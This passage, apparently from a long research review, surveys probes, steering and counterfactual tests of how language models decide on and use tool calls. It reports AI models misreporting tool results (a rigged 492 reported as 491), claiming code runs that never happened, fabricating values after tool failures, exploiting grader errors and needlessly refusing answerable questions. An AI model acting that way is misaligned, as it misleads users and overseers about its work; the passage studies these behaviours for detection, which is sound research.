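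A prediction that the model can answer without a tool doesn't show that the answer is already in its activations, since the model may still have to work it out as it writes. An accurate probe also doesn't necessarily detect the model's choice of whether to call a tool. In Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues could tell action requests from analysis requests with an AUROC above 0.9 as early as layer 1, but the state that controls the call formed about 20 layers later. The early probe was detecting the wording of the request, before the model had chosen whether to call a tool.

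### Warnings before an agent acts

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) wanted to warn operators before an AI agent makes a mistake. Placing a trade is one of their examples of a consequential action. They trained two probes on each of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether a tool action carries low, medium or high risk.

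Their labels came from a dataset of recorded multi-step tasks published by Nvidia. The researchers labeled a step as needing a tool if the reference record contained a call at that point, even if the model could have managed without one. They assigned risk levels by keyword. Looking something up was usually low risk, creating or changing data was medium, and logging in, sending messages or running dangerous commands was high.

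The need probes were right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, where about half the steps needed a tool. The risk probes were right on 90.3% and 88.5%, but most calls were low risk, so a rule that labelled every call low risk would have been right on 88.8% and 86.7% of the same steps. The risk probes scored only 0.64 and 0.62 on macro-F1, which weights the three risk levels equally and has a maximum of 1. They did identify 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, while the rule would have identified none.

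Tatsat and Shater trained these probes on sparse autoencoder features. Probes on the raw activations predicted better on the same dataset, but a reviewer can inspect named features. Some names are informative. For example, Gemma's strongest risk features concerned passwords and logins. But the strongest features for tool need included numbers, punctuation and legal language, from which a reviewer can learn little about why a particular step needs a tool.

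The researchers also switched off the highest-ranked features and reran the need probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed four of the ten predictions for GPT-OSS, and removing 200 changed one for Gemma. The researchers altered only the probe's input and never ran the model with the features removed. As they note, the results show which features the monitor relies on, but not whether those features affect the model's behaviour. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, changed the activations of the running model and watched its output.

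A monitor can be useful without that causal evidence. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. Execution logs have no entry for a call that never happened, so an operator would not learn of these omissions from them. In the main test, the GPT-OSS probe also raised false alarms on 225 of 966 steps that needed no tool.

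### When an intervention repairs the call

Most of these experiments treat the decision as a choice between calling a tool and not calling one. A real assistant can also ask the user for missing information or decline the request. Li and Li (2026) point out in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* that with four options, moving a model away from a wrong choice does not guarantee that it makes the right one.

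One audit tracked what happened to each choice. A probe looks for signs of a particular error, such as calling a tool when the model should ask a question. If the probe detects the error, software reruns the prompt with an added vector intended to correct the error. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the probe triggered this intervention on 200 wrong choices and 93 correct ones.

| Choice before the intervention | Result | Number |
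|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct choice | 107 |
| Wrong | A different error | 46 |
| Wrong | No change | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
| Correct | Now wrong | 52 |

The intervention produced a net gain of 107 − 52 = 55 correct choices, but it spoiled more than half of the correct choices it was applied to. Li and Li illustrate the problem with flight requests, where the intervention moves the model from searching to asking for more information. This change is right if the user forgot to give a departure city. If no available tool can handle the request, the model should decline, so asking is a new error. If the user has already supplied everything, the change replaces a correct call with an unnecessary question.

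For three other models, Li and Li fixed the vectors, their strengths and the criteria for success before opening the test data. In all three models, each vector beat all 59 random vectors it was compared with. Only Qwen3-8B met the full criteria, because the results for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were too uncertain to pass. In Qwen3-8B, 38 of the 52 wrong choices that changed became correct, and none of the 211 initially correct choices became wrong. But the intervention acted on only six of those 211, so there is little evidence about how safe it is when it acts on a correct choice.

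Earlier experiments on two more models gave weaker results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the fitted one, and in Mistral-7B random vectors did better on average. A researcher who tested only the fitted vector could have mistaken the effect of a general disturbance for control over the choice.

Li and Li also found that an error a probe can detect in the activations can't always be corrected by changing them. The probe's accuracy stayed roughly level across the middle layers, while the effect of the intervention dropped sharply in later ones. There may also be a way to get the benefit without changing activations. In Qwen3-8B, directly adjusting the scores of the possible actions produced 37 correct choices, compared with 38 for the vector.

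Even for Qwen3-8B, the audit covers only the type of action. To repair a whole call, an intervention would also have to lead to the right tool, valid arguments and a successful run. Whether probes can detect errors in the code a model writes is a separate question. Further training can also change when a model calls tools, so researchers would need to retest a vector or probe on each new version.

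### Tools that change answers without a call

Simply offering a model a tool can change its answer. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, then asked the same questions with a related but unnecessary tool available, such as one that looks up astronomical data.

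Without the tool, the models answered 2,945 of 3,000 questions correctly, or 98.2%. With the tool available, 1,056 of those answers became wrong, and overall accuracy fell to 63.5%. The effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Trials with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
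| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Unnecessary calls probably explain much of the loss for Llama, but they cannot explain most of it for Flash-Lite, which rarely called the tool. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly named the anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The execution log for that exchange would be empty, and the reply would pass a test that checked only whether the model avoided an irrelevant tool.

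Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. As evidence, they found that a short instruction saying that tools are optional and do not restrict the model's general knowledge raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4% and Llama's to 83.6%. But with this instruction, GPT-OSS used its tool less often on questions that needed it (72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%).

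The study measured only behaviour, so its explanation of what happens inside the models remains a hypothesis. It also ran each question once per condition, and one of the six models under test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers. Researchers could test the explanation in Llama, whose weights are public, by copying activations from a run without the tool into a run with it and checking whether the correct answer returns. Activations might explain something here that the record of calls misses, because the tool's description affects the forward passes even if the tool never runs.

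### Calls that rest on false assumptions

A call can also fail for reasons outside the model. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model edits and tests software. They looked for hallucinated tool calls, which assume something false about the environment. In one, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that contained only `Env`.

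Shan and colleagues define such calls formally. Let s be the state of the environment just before the call, φ(a) the set of conditions that call a assumes, and ψ(p, s) a check of whether condition p holds in s. The false assumptions are

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false},

and the call is hallucinated if this set contains anything. The researchers found at least one such call in 1,931 runs, or 43.9%. The rate was 46.6% among runs that failed and 32.3% among those that solved the task, so an agent can often recover. The overall figure depends on the sample, in which failed runs outnumbered successful ones by about four to one. Of the 120,801 individual calls, 9,595 (about 8%) were hallucinated.

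The state of the tool's environment is outside the network. Activations may show that the model expects a file to exist, or perhaps that it is uncertain, but they can't show whether the file is there. If another program deletes the file after the agent last listed the folder, and nothing in the context reports the change, the activations before the next call are the same as if the file still existed.

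Ordinary software can check many of these facts without reading any activations. More than 85% of the hallucinated calls involved files and folders or the names of Python modules and their contents. The researchers' tool, StateMirror, works out what a proposed call assumes and compares this with the live environment before the call runs. In a test on 2,508 actions by four coding agents, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls, judging by its overall score. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. When SWE-agent received the warnings during live tasks, it corrected 97.8% of the flagged calls.

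## Did the tool's result decide the answer?

A tool call can run without error and still contribute nothing to the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. The agent wrote and ran a Python script before answering. An execution log would list this call as a success, but the script only reloaded and redisplayed the original photograph. A model without tools gave the right answer at the first attempt.

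Researchers can find out whether a tool's result affected an answer by changing the result and running the model again. This counterfactual test doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. A developer whose own software runs the tools can edit the result in a transcript and let the model continue from there, even if the model runs on another company's servers.

### Four ways to change a return

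In the multiplication example, Python returned 4371015701. Suppose a researcher changes one digit, so that the model receives 4371815701, and leaves everything before it as it was. If r is the original return and r′ the altered one, the effect of the change is

P(answer = r′ | return = r′) − P(answer = r′ | return = r).

Software usually picks each token partly at random, so estimating these probabilities takes repeated runs. An effect near 1 shows that the tool's result decides the answer to this problem, but the model may still have had the correct product on its own and not used it.

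An effect near 0 is harder to interpret. If the model still writes 4,371,015,701 after the return is altered, it must have got the correct digit from somewhere else, most likely by calculating. But it may still copy returns that look right and reject only those that fail a check. For example, the two factors end in 7 and 3, so their product must end in 1, and a model could reject a wrong last digit while accepting a wrong digit in the middle.

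The other three changes answer slightly different questions.

| Change | If the answer is now wrong | If the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the return | The model depended on the returned text, or its absence disrupted the model | The model could manage without the result, but may have used it when it was there |
| Replace the return with an error message | The model asserted a value that the tool did not supply | The model had another source for the value |
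| Run the model without tools | The model did not solve the problem alone under that prompt | The tool was not necessary |

When a tool returns an error, the best reply may be to give no answer, so researchers also need to record whether the model reports the failure. Running the model without tools removes the tool's description from the prompt as well as the tool's result. Paturi and colleagues found that the description can change an answer even when the model never calls the tool.

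The tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same problem. If the model has already worked out the product and Python returns the same number, either is enough to produce the answer. Withholding Python's result would then leave the answer unchanged, which could suggest that the model doesn't use tool results. Altering the result is more informative because the two sources then give different numbers.

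### When memory and a tool disagree

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) creates such disagreements on purpose and controls which source is right. It uses 542 factual questions with short answers. Each question has a tool call that can run, a verified answer and at least one plausible wrong answer of the same type, such as a different person or date.

The researchers first asked each model every question without a tool and required a best guess. They then asked again and supplied a tool result they had chosen. Let g be the verified answer, m the model's answer without the tool, and r the supplied result. Each of m and r may or may not match g, which gives four cases, each with its own best response.

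| | Correct return (r = g) | Wrong return (r ≠ g) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer without the tool (m = g)** | Give the shared answer | Keep m |
| **Wrong answer without the tool (m ≠ g)** | Follow the tool | Reject both and point out the conflict |

A model that always follows the tool fails in the right-hand column, and one that always keeps its own answer fails in the bottom row. The researchers also tested cases where the tool returned an error message or nothing, and they repeated everything with three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 6,504 test episodes. The main results come from four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, all trained to follow instructions.

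| Model | Kept a correct answer against a wrong return | Followed a correct return after a wrong answer | Repeated a wrong return after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |

In these models, the tool's result usually decides the answer, whether or not the result is correct and whether or not the model could have answered correctly alone. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong results and found none that acknowledged a disagreement with the tool.

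However, following the tool is often sensible. Under one wording, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 162 of the 542 questions (about 30%) correctly from memory. If it had to rely on one source for every question, it should choose any tool that is right more often than that. The low retention rates show that the models rarely make an exception for the questions they can answer. The prompt also required a guess, so some of their correct answers may have been weak guesses that they had good reason to give up.

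The rates depend on how the result is presented. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 percentage points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other models showed no clear change. Rewording the instructions changed each model's retention rate by 7 to 15 points, and the models did not rank in the same order under all three wordings.

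It is difficult to make a model resist wrong returns without also making it distrust correct ones. An instruction to judge which source was more likely to be right raised Llama's retention by 32 points but made it follow correct returns 9 points less often. The instruction also made Llama much less likely to decline to answer after an error message. Fine-tuning on examples of good choices raised Gemma's retention by 17 points and its rate of following correct returns by 5.6 points. The same training raised Mistral's retention by 41.8 points but lowered its rate of following correct returns by 27.6 points.

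A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its correct answer in 21% of conflicts and followed a correct tool in 96%. This was a single test of a compressed version of the model, and the study included no proprietary systems, so the rates may differ in the leading models of late 2026.

### Correct results that models ignore

Models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python sometimes make the opposite mistake. In one example from Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is

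u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81,

which has its minimum of 17 at u = 16. The model had reasoned its way to 18. Python returned 17, and the model answered 18.

The researchers call this failure "Tool Ignored". They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by models trained with reinforcement learning. Among the wrong solutions, 40% to 60% contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and Python's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model kept to its reasoning. Ignored correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

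These figures come from reading transcripts, not from changing what the tool returned. For the 15% figure, the auditing model had to judge whether the code had returned a correct result in solutions that ended with a wrong answer. The count may therefore include cases where the audited model misread or miscopied the tool's number, as well as cases where it used its own instead.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they count different things. The 15% is a share of errors. If a model solves 80% of its problems and ignores a correct tool result in 15% of its failures, those failures make up only 3% of all its attempts. The 6.5% to 17.1% in MemToC is a share of the cases in which the model had a correct answer and the tool returned a wrong one.

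The mathematics problems also differ from MemToC in their setup. In the mathematics problems, the model has often written a long argument for its own answer before the tool's result arrives, so both answers are in its context. In MemToC, the model gave its own answer in a separate run. The tool in MemToC also looks like a reference source, whereas in the mathematics problems Python runs code that the model has just written, so an unexpected output may mean either that the reasoning is wrong or that the code has a bug. In one prompt, Xu and colleagues even told the model that it "can choose to believe or not believe" the code's output. Neither study varied all these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

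Xu and colleagues also tried to correct the problem. When the model finished a piece of code, their software calculated the model's confidence in it as

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position i of the code. If C was at least 0.96, the software inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise it inserted one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points in all eight models tested.

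The gain suggests that the models often had the information they needed but did not use it. Accuracy fell when the threshold was set so low that the model always relied on the tool, so the models were sometimes right not to rely on it.

### Values that no tool returned

Sometimes a tool returns nothing usable and the model gives a value anyway. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with questions about fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a bank account or a patient's latest blood test, so no model could know the answers from training. Their software forced the model to call the tool, then returned an unusable result no matter how often the model retried.

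The researchers count a response as dishonest if it gives a value without warning that it may be unreliable, or if it declines to give one, citing a rule or limitation that does not exist. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and prompted it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Of 688 responses, 14.1% were dishonest, and nearly all of these gave a value. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

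| What the tool returned | Status in the return | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired information | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

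If the tool's result is marked as a failure, the model only has to pass that on, but if the status is "ok", the model has to work out from the contents that the value is unusable. This seems to be hardest when something else appears where the value should be, and easier when the value is visibly missing.

The prompt matters too, because it called for an answer and included no instructions for when there was none. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin each reply with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. The share of dishonest responses fell to 0.87%; 92 responses improved and one got worse. None of the nine commercial or open-source agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

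The 45.3% includes more than invented values, because replies that give the account balance as "#Zx!!" and as $4,182.30 both count as fabrications. A user would notice the first immediately. The second is more dangerous, but software can often catch it by checking whether the number appears anywhere in what the tool returned. This check works best for values that the model should copy exactly, since a legitimate calculation on the returned data also produces numbers that aren't in it.

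A model may still answer after a tool returns a clear error message. In MemToC, Qwen2.5-7B declined 89% of the time when the tool reported that the service was unavailable, but only 43% when it reported a timeout or a denied permission. The questions were about real facts, so the model may have answered from memory rather than made something up.

A model can also report a run that never happened. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce described its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway, and in one conversation it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. An execution log would settle such a case, but users who see only the conversation don't have one. The experiments by Sethi and colleagues don't show whether newer models still make such claims, because they forced a real tool call in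 every run.

### Calls that only confirm

Many calls return a correct result that the model already has. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give an example from the 2024 AIME. A player picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery draws four. If at least two match, what is the probability that all four do? The number of draws with at least two matches is

(6 × 15) + (4 × 6) + 1 = 115,

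and only one of them matches completely, so the probability is 1/115. The problem asks for the sum of numerator and denominator, which is 116. The model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, worked all this out in words and stated the answer. It then wrote a Python program to repeat the count, and Python returned 116.

Su and colleagues call this confirmatory tool use. They detected it by checking whether the answer appeared in the model's text before the tool call. The pattern was clearest when a related model solved standard mathematics problems, where it appeared in 81% of solutions. Those solutions used 1.77 times as much computation as the others.

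A confirming call may still be useful as a check. If Python had returned 117, the model might have looked for a mistake, or it might have ignored the result as it did in the distance problem. Withholding the result cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the model would probably answer 116 either way. Altering the result could, but Su and colleagues were studying the overhead of the calls and did not run that test.

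Guo and colleagues looked for tool calls that made a difference in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images. Both write code to crop or enlarge an image or to calculate something from it. For each agent, they took the problems on which it had called a tool and reran it with an instruction to reason only in text.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the tool | 52.3% | 71.3% |
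| Wrong with and without the tool | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |

DeepEyesV2 could therefore solve, without a tool, about 62% of the problems on which it used one. For Thyme, the figure was about 75%. Tool use corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, and some of these changes may be chance variation between runs.

The researchers also trained a separate model on similar data without any tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by this model, by DeepEyesV2 without tools, or by both. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These combined percentages can be higher than the percentage either alternative would reach alone.

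Guo and colleagues then edited the agents' transcripts, either emptying the tool's return but keeping the call, or deleting the call but keeping the return. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with the full exchange, 87.1% with the return emptied and 80.2% with the call deleted. The code therefore seems to have mattered more than the result of running it, perhaps because writing the code helped the agent work through the question. On a set of mathematics problems, emptying the return lowered DeepEyesV2's score from 52.2% to 48.0%, so the results did help somewhat there. Neither edit changed Thyme's scores much.

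In other cases, the tool's result could not have contained the evidence for the answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two agents that crop images to find small objects. For each question an agent answered correctly, GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops showed the object. At least one did in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. In the remaining cases, the agent cropped the wrong part of the image but still answered correctly. It may have seen the object in the full image or guessed from the answer options.

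A reader of such a transcript would see a search, a cropped image and a correct answer, and might assume that each led to the next. Hou and colleagues suspect that training encourages tool calls that don't affect the answer, because it rewards correct answers, and sometimes any use of a tool, without checking what the tool produced. When they trained a model with an additional reward for crops that contained useful evidence, its crops showed the right object much more often and its answers were no less accurate.

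### When running the code makes the difference

The image agents mostly faced questions they could answer by looking. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task that requires a long exact calculation and that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training. The model has to reconstruct a hidden rule from rows of zeros and ones. Each row has a label

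y = a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_gM_g ⊕ M_{g+1}.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Each term M is 1 when three specific positions out of twelve all contain a 1. The row also contains a switch a for each term, which determines whether that term counts. The model receives the first g terms and 32 labelled rows, and must find the three positions that define the next term. To do this, it has to calculate the known terms for every row and cancel them out, so the work grows with g. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

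The researchers tested two recent commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6, with and without a tool for running code.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 without tools | Sol 5.6 with tools | Opus 4.8 without tools | Opus 4.8 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

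With tools, Sol failed six times at 255 terms, and four of those failures were server errors. On the longer problems, almost every success depended on having the tool. But this comparison alone does not show that the returned results caused those successes. Writing a program might have helped the models organise the problem, and a second turn gave them a chance to reconsider.

To separate these explanations, Koplow and colleagues ran another experiment on two smaller models, versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. Once a model had solved a step with 31 known terms by running code, they gave it new rows for the next step and told it that it could no longer run any code. They left the whole exchange in its context, including the working program and its output. The model could make a first attempt and three revisions.

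Accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The smaller model got 0.2% right at first and none after its revisions, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%. Both had an example of a working program and several chances to reflect, but no tool results for the new rows. Only exact answers counted, so the old program may have helped with parts of the work without raising the score, but it clearly did not replace running the code. The opposite happened with DeepEyesV2 on charts, where emptying the tool's result lowered the score by only one point.

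With 127 known terms, the larger Qwen3 model often needed only one tool call, but the smaller one needed several rounds of running its program, reading the output or error message and correcting the code. The results of the earlier calls also affected the answer, even though no part of them appears in it.

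## What do activations add once the result has come back?

Altering a tool's result shows whether the model's answer depends on it. When the answer stays the same, the test does not show where the answer came from. The model may have worked it out before the call, rejected the result and recalculated, or deliberately misreported the result. All three can produce the same transcript, so researchers have looked for differences in the activations.

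### A rigged tool that returned 492

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety. In Anthropic's automated tests, when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one.

In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported the result as 491 and did not mention the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same test and adds that the developer's instructions presented tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but told the model to report results accurately.

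The number was right, but the model's statement about the tool was false, and the user had no way to check that statement. When Anthropic's researchers first looked at the activations, they found features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

The features alone were not enough to settle this, because their names describe only what they correlate with. These features were named for deception, false information and deliberate errors. Such a feature might activate because the model is about to mislead someone, because it has detected a false statement, or because the text is about falsehood.

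### Two paths to the reply

Anthropic then computed an attribution graph for the reply. It showed two paths competing to determine the number. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and under standard sampling the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores:

P(491) / P(492) = e^(z₄₉₁ − z₄₉₂).

One path started at the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active, and raised the score of 492. The other started at the user's question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active because the model had already computed the answer while reading. When the model wrote its reply, it attended to both places, but more strongly to its earlier answer. Anthropic concluded that this earlier computation, not an intention to deceive, put 491 in the reply.

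A behavioural test could have shown that Opus 4.6 can solve the problem without a tool, but not when it solved it in this conversation. The graph traces 491 to the question, which came before the tool ran. This counts against the idea that the model saw the tool's result of 492, became suspicious and recalculated.

Neither account explains why the model gave its own answer more weight than the tool's. The graph also estimates causal influence from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes in the activations. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the question and check whether the model then reports 492.

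The graph also describes a single reply. If 491 and 492 were the only possible tokens and the score for 491 were one point higher, the model would choose 491 about 73% of the time and 492 about 27%. To find out how often the model misreports a result, researchers need to run it repeatedly on many problems.

### Signs of deception after the false report

Features for deception and mistakes were active on the tokens after 491. Anthropic looked for further evidence with an activation oracle that wrote free-form descriptions of activations instead of answering questions about them. The oracle appears to be an early form of the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May.

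An NLA consists of two language models. One describes an activation h in words, z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The description therefore has to carry information about h, but the objective does not require every statement in it to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has read. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true.

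On the token after 491, the oracle's description included "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". Taken literally, this is incorrect, because 491 is the right answer to the problem. It makes sense if the "answer" is the model's false report of what the tool returned, which was 492. It would also make sense if the model, having read 492, now represented 491 as a mathematical error.

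Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message. The results included "hmm, are you sure?" and "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Since the user supposedly could not see the tool's output, these doubts may reflect what the model itself had registered. But users often ask chatbots whether they are sure, so these messages would be stronger evidence if compared with ones sampled after an accurate report.

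A model chooses each token using the activations at the position before it. The network computes the activations at the position of 491 only when it reads that number back in. A deception feature there or later therefore cannot have caused the model to write 491, though it could still affect what the model writes next.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception at the false number but not on the tokens before it. They take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing supports their interpretation, although a missing reference is weak evidence that the activations did not contain the idea. In another of their tests, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, yet the descriptions of neighbouring tokens contained no reference to this suspicion. Whether a reference appears can also depend on the layer. In a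 different model, trained to exploit errors in an automated grader, descriptions from an NLA near the middle of the network referred to those errors, but descriptions from one at a later layer did not.

The evidence explains one output well. The model wrote 491 because it had already computed 491, and it probably registered the conflict with the tool afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how often the model makes such false reports, and other cases may have other causes, especially when the surprising result isn't a number. One episode also doesn't establish what the model intends in general. Anthropic found no evidence that the behaviour extends to other forms of deception, but noted that it could in theory.

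The report is still inaccurate, even though the cause was harmless. The model had instructions to report results accurately, and if it registered the mismatch just after writing 491, it could have corrected itself in the next sentence.

### When the model has no answer of its own

Anthropic could find two competing paths because the problem was easy enough for the model to solve while reading it. If the task had been to report the output of a random oracle, which no model can predict, the attribution graph would have had no second path from an answer the model had computed itself.

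If someone rigged that tool to return a wrong string, the model would most likely copy it. Nothing in the activations could mark it as wrong, because to the model a correct string and a wrong one are equally random. In symbols, let r be the returned string and A the activations after the return. For any probe g,

P[g(A) = "wrong" | r is wrong] = P[g(A) = "wrong" | r is correct],

provided the tool gives no other clue and its wrong strings are as random as its correct ones. The probe can do no better than guess.

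Activations could show that the model's report differs from the string the tool returned, since both are in the context, but ordinary software can find the same mismatch by comparing the two texts. Checking whether the returned string is correct is harder, and activations help with that only if the model has an independent way to judge it.

A model is best placed to notice a wrong tool result when it could have solved the problem without the tool. If the calculation was beyond it, a wrong but plausible result may leave no sign in its activations. Many tasks fall between these extremes. For example, a model that cannot multiply two long numbers may still recognise that the product it gets back has an impossible last digit, and features related to errors might then become active even though the model has no answer of its own.

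### A missing image and a test that never ran

Anthropic has since looked for similar mismatches on a larger scale. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, May 2026) describes how researchers gave an AI investigator sparse autoencoder features and other tools. It searched transcripts already flagged as concerning for places where the model's activations did not match its stated reasoning. The most notable pattern was what Anthropic calls "knowing dishonesty", in which the activations indicated that the model represented its output as incorrect.

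In one case, a user asked the model to describe an image that was not there, and the model invented a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, but a feature for missing attachments was active during that reasoning. A tool result with an empty field is a closely similar case, though the card does not report testing it. Unlike the deception features in the 491 episode, this feature was active while the model was still reasoning, so it could in principle have affected the final answer, but the card does not show that it did.

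In a later example, no tool produced the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, describes a coding session in which the model, unable to run code, wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and stated that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". An NLA described the model on those tokens as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The activations came from an early version of the model.

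The transcript already showed that the claim was false, because the session had no tool for running code. The NLA added evidence that the model represented its account as invented. That would help a developer work out whether the model had confused a plan with a completed run, but it does not explain why the model invented the test.

These examples do not show how common such cases are, because the investigators worked mainly from transcripts already flagged as concerning. Anthropic also compared models more broadly by scoring them on "input hallucination", which includes misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models, in about 4,100 investigations per model. The score is based on the models' behaviour, not their activations, and it combines tool outputs with the other kinds of input.

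### Comparing the tools with a transcript reader

A careful reader might have reached some of these conclusions from the transcripts alone. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how much three activation-reading tools add to what a reader can already see. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the NLA.

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is an automated system that samples 30 responses to a prompt from a model and uses a second language model to look for unexpected behaviour in them. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and samples 30 new responses after each edit. A classifier answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.

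In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names apparently caused the error, since Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

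The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. If p is the original rate and p′ the rate after the edit, they counted a claim as

- true if |p′ − p| was at least 50 percentage points
- false if |p′ − p| was at most 15 percentage points.

They left out the cases in between. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and the proposed edit, without seeing the outcome, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also use one of the tools to read the target model's activations up to five times. An activation oracle let it ask questions about a stretch of text, while an NLA or a sparse autoencoder gave it descriptions or features for up to 32 tokens at a time.

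The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is guessing) for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The researchers repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
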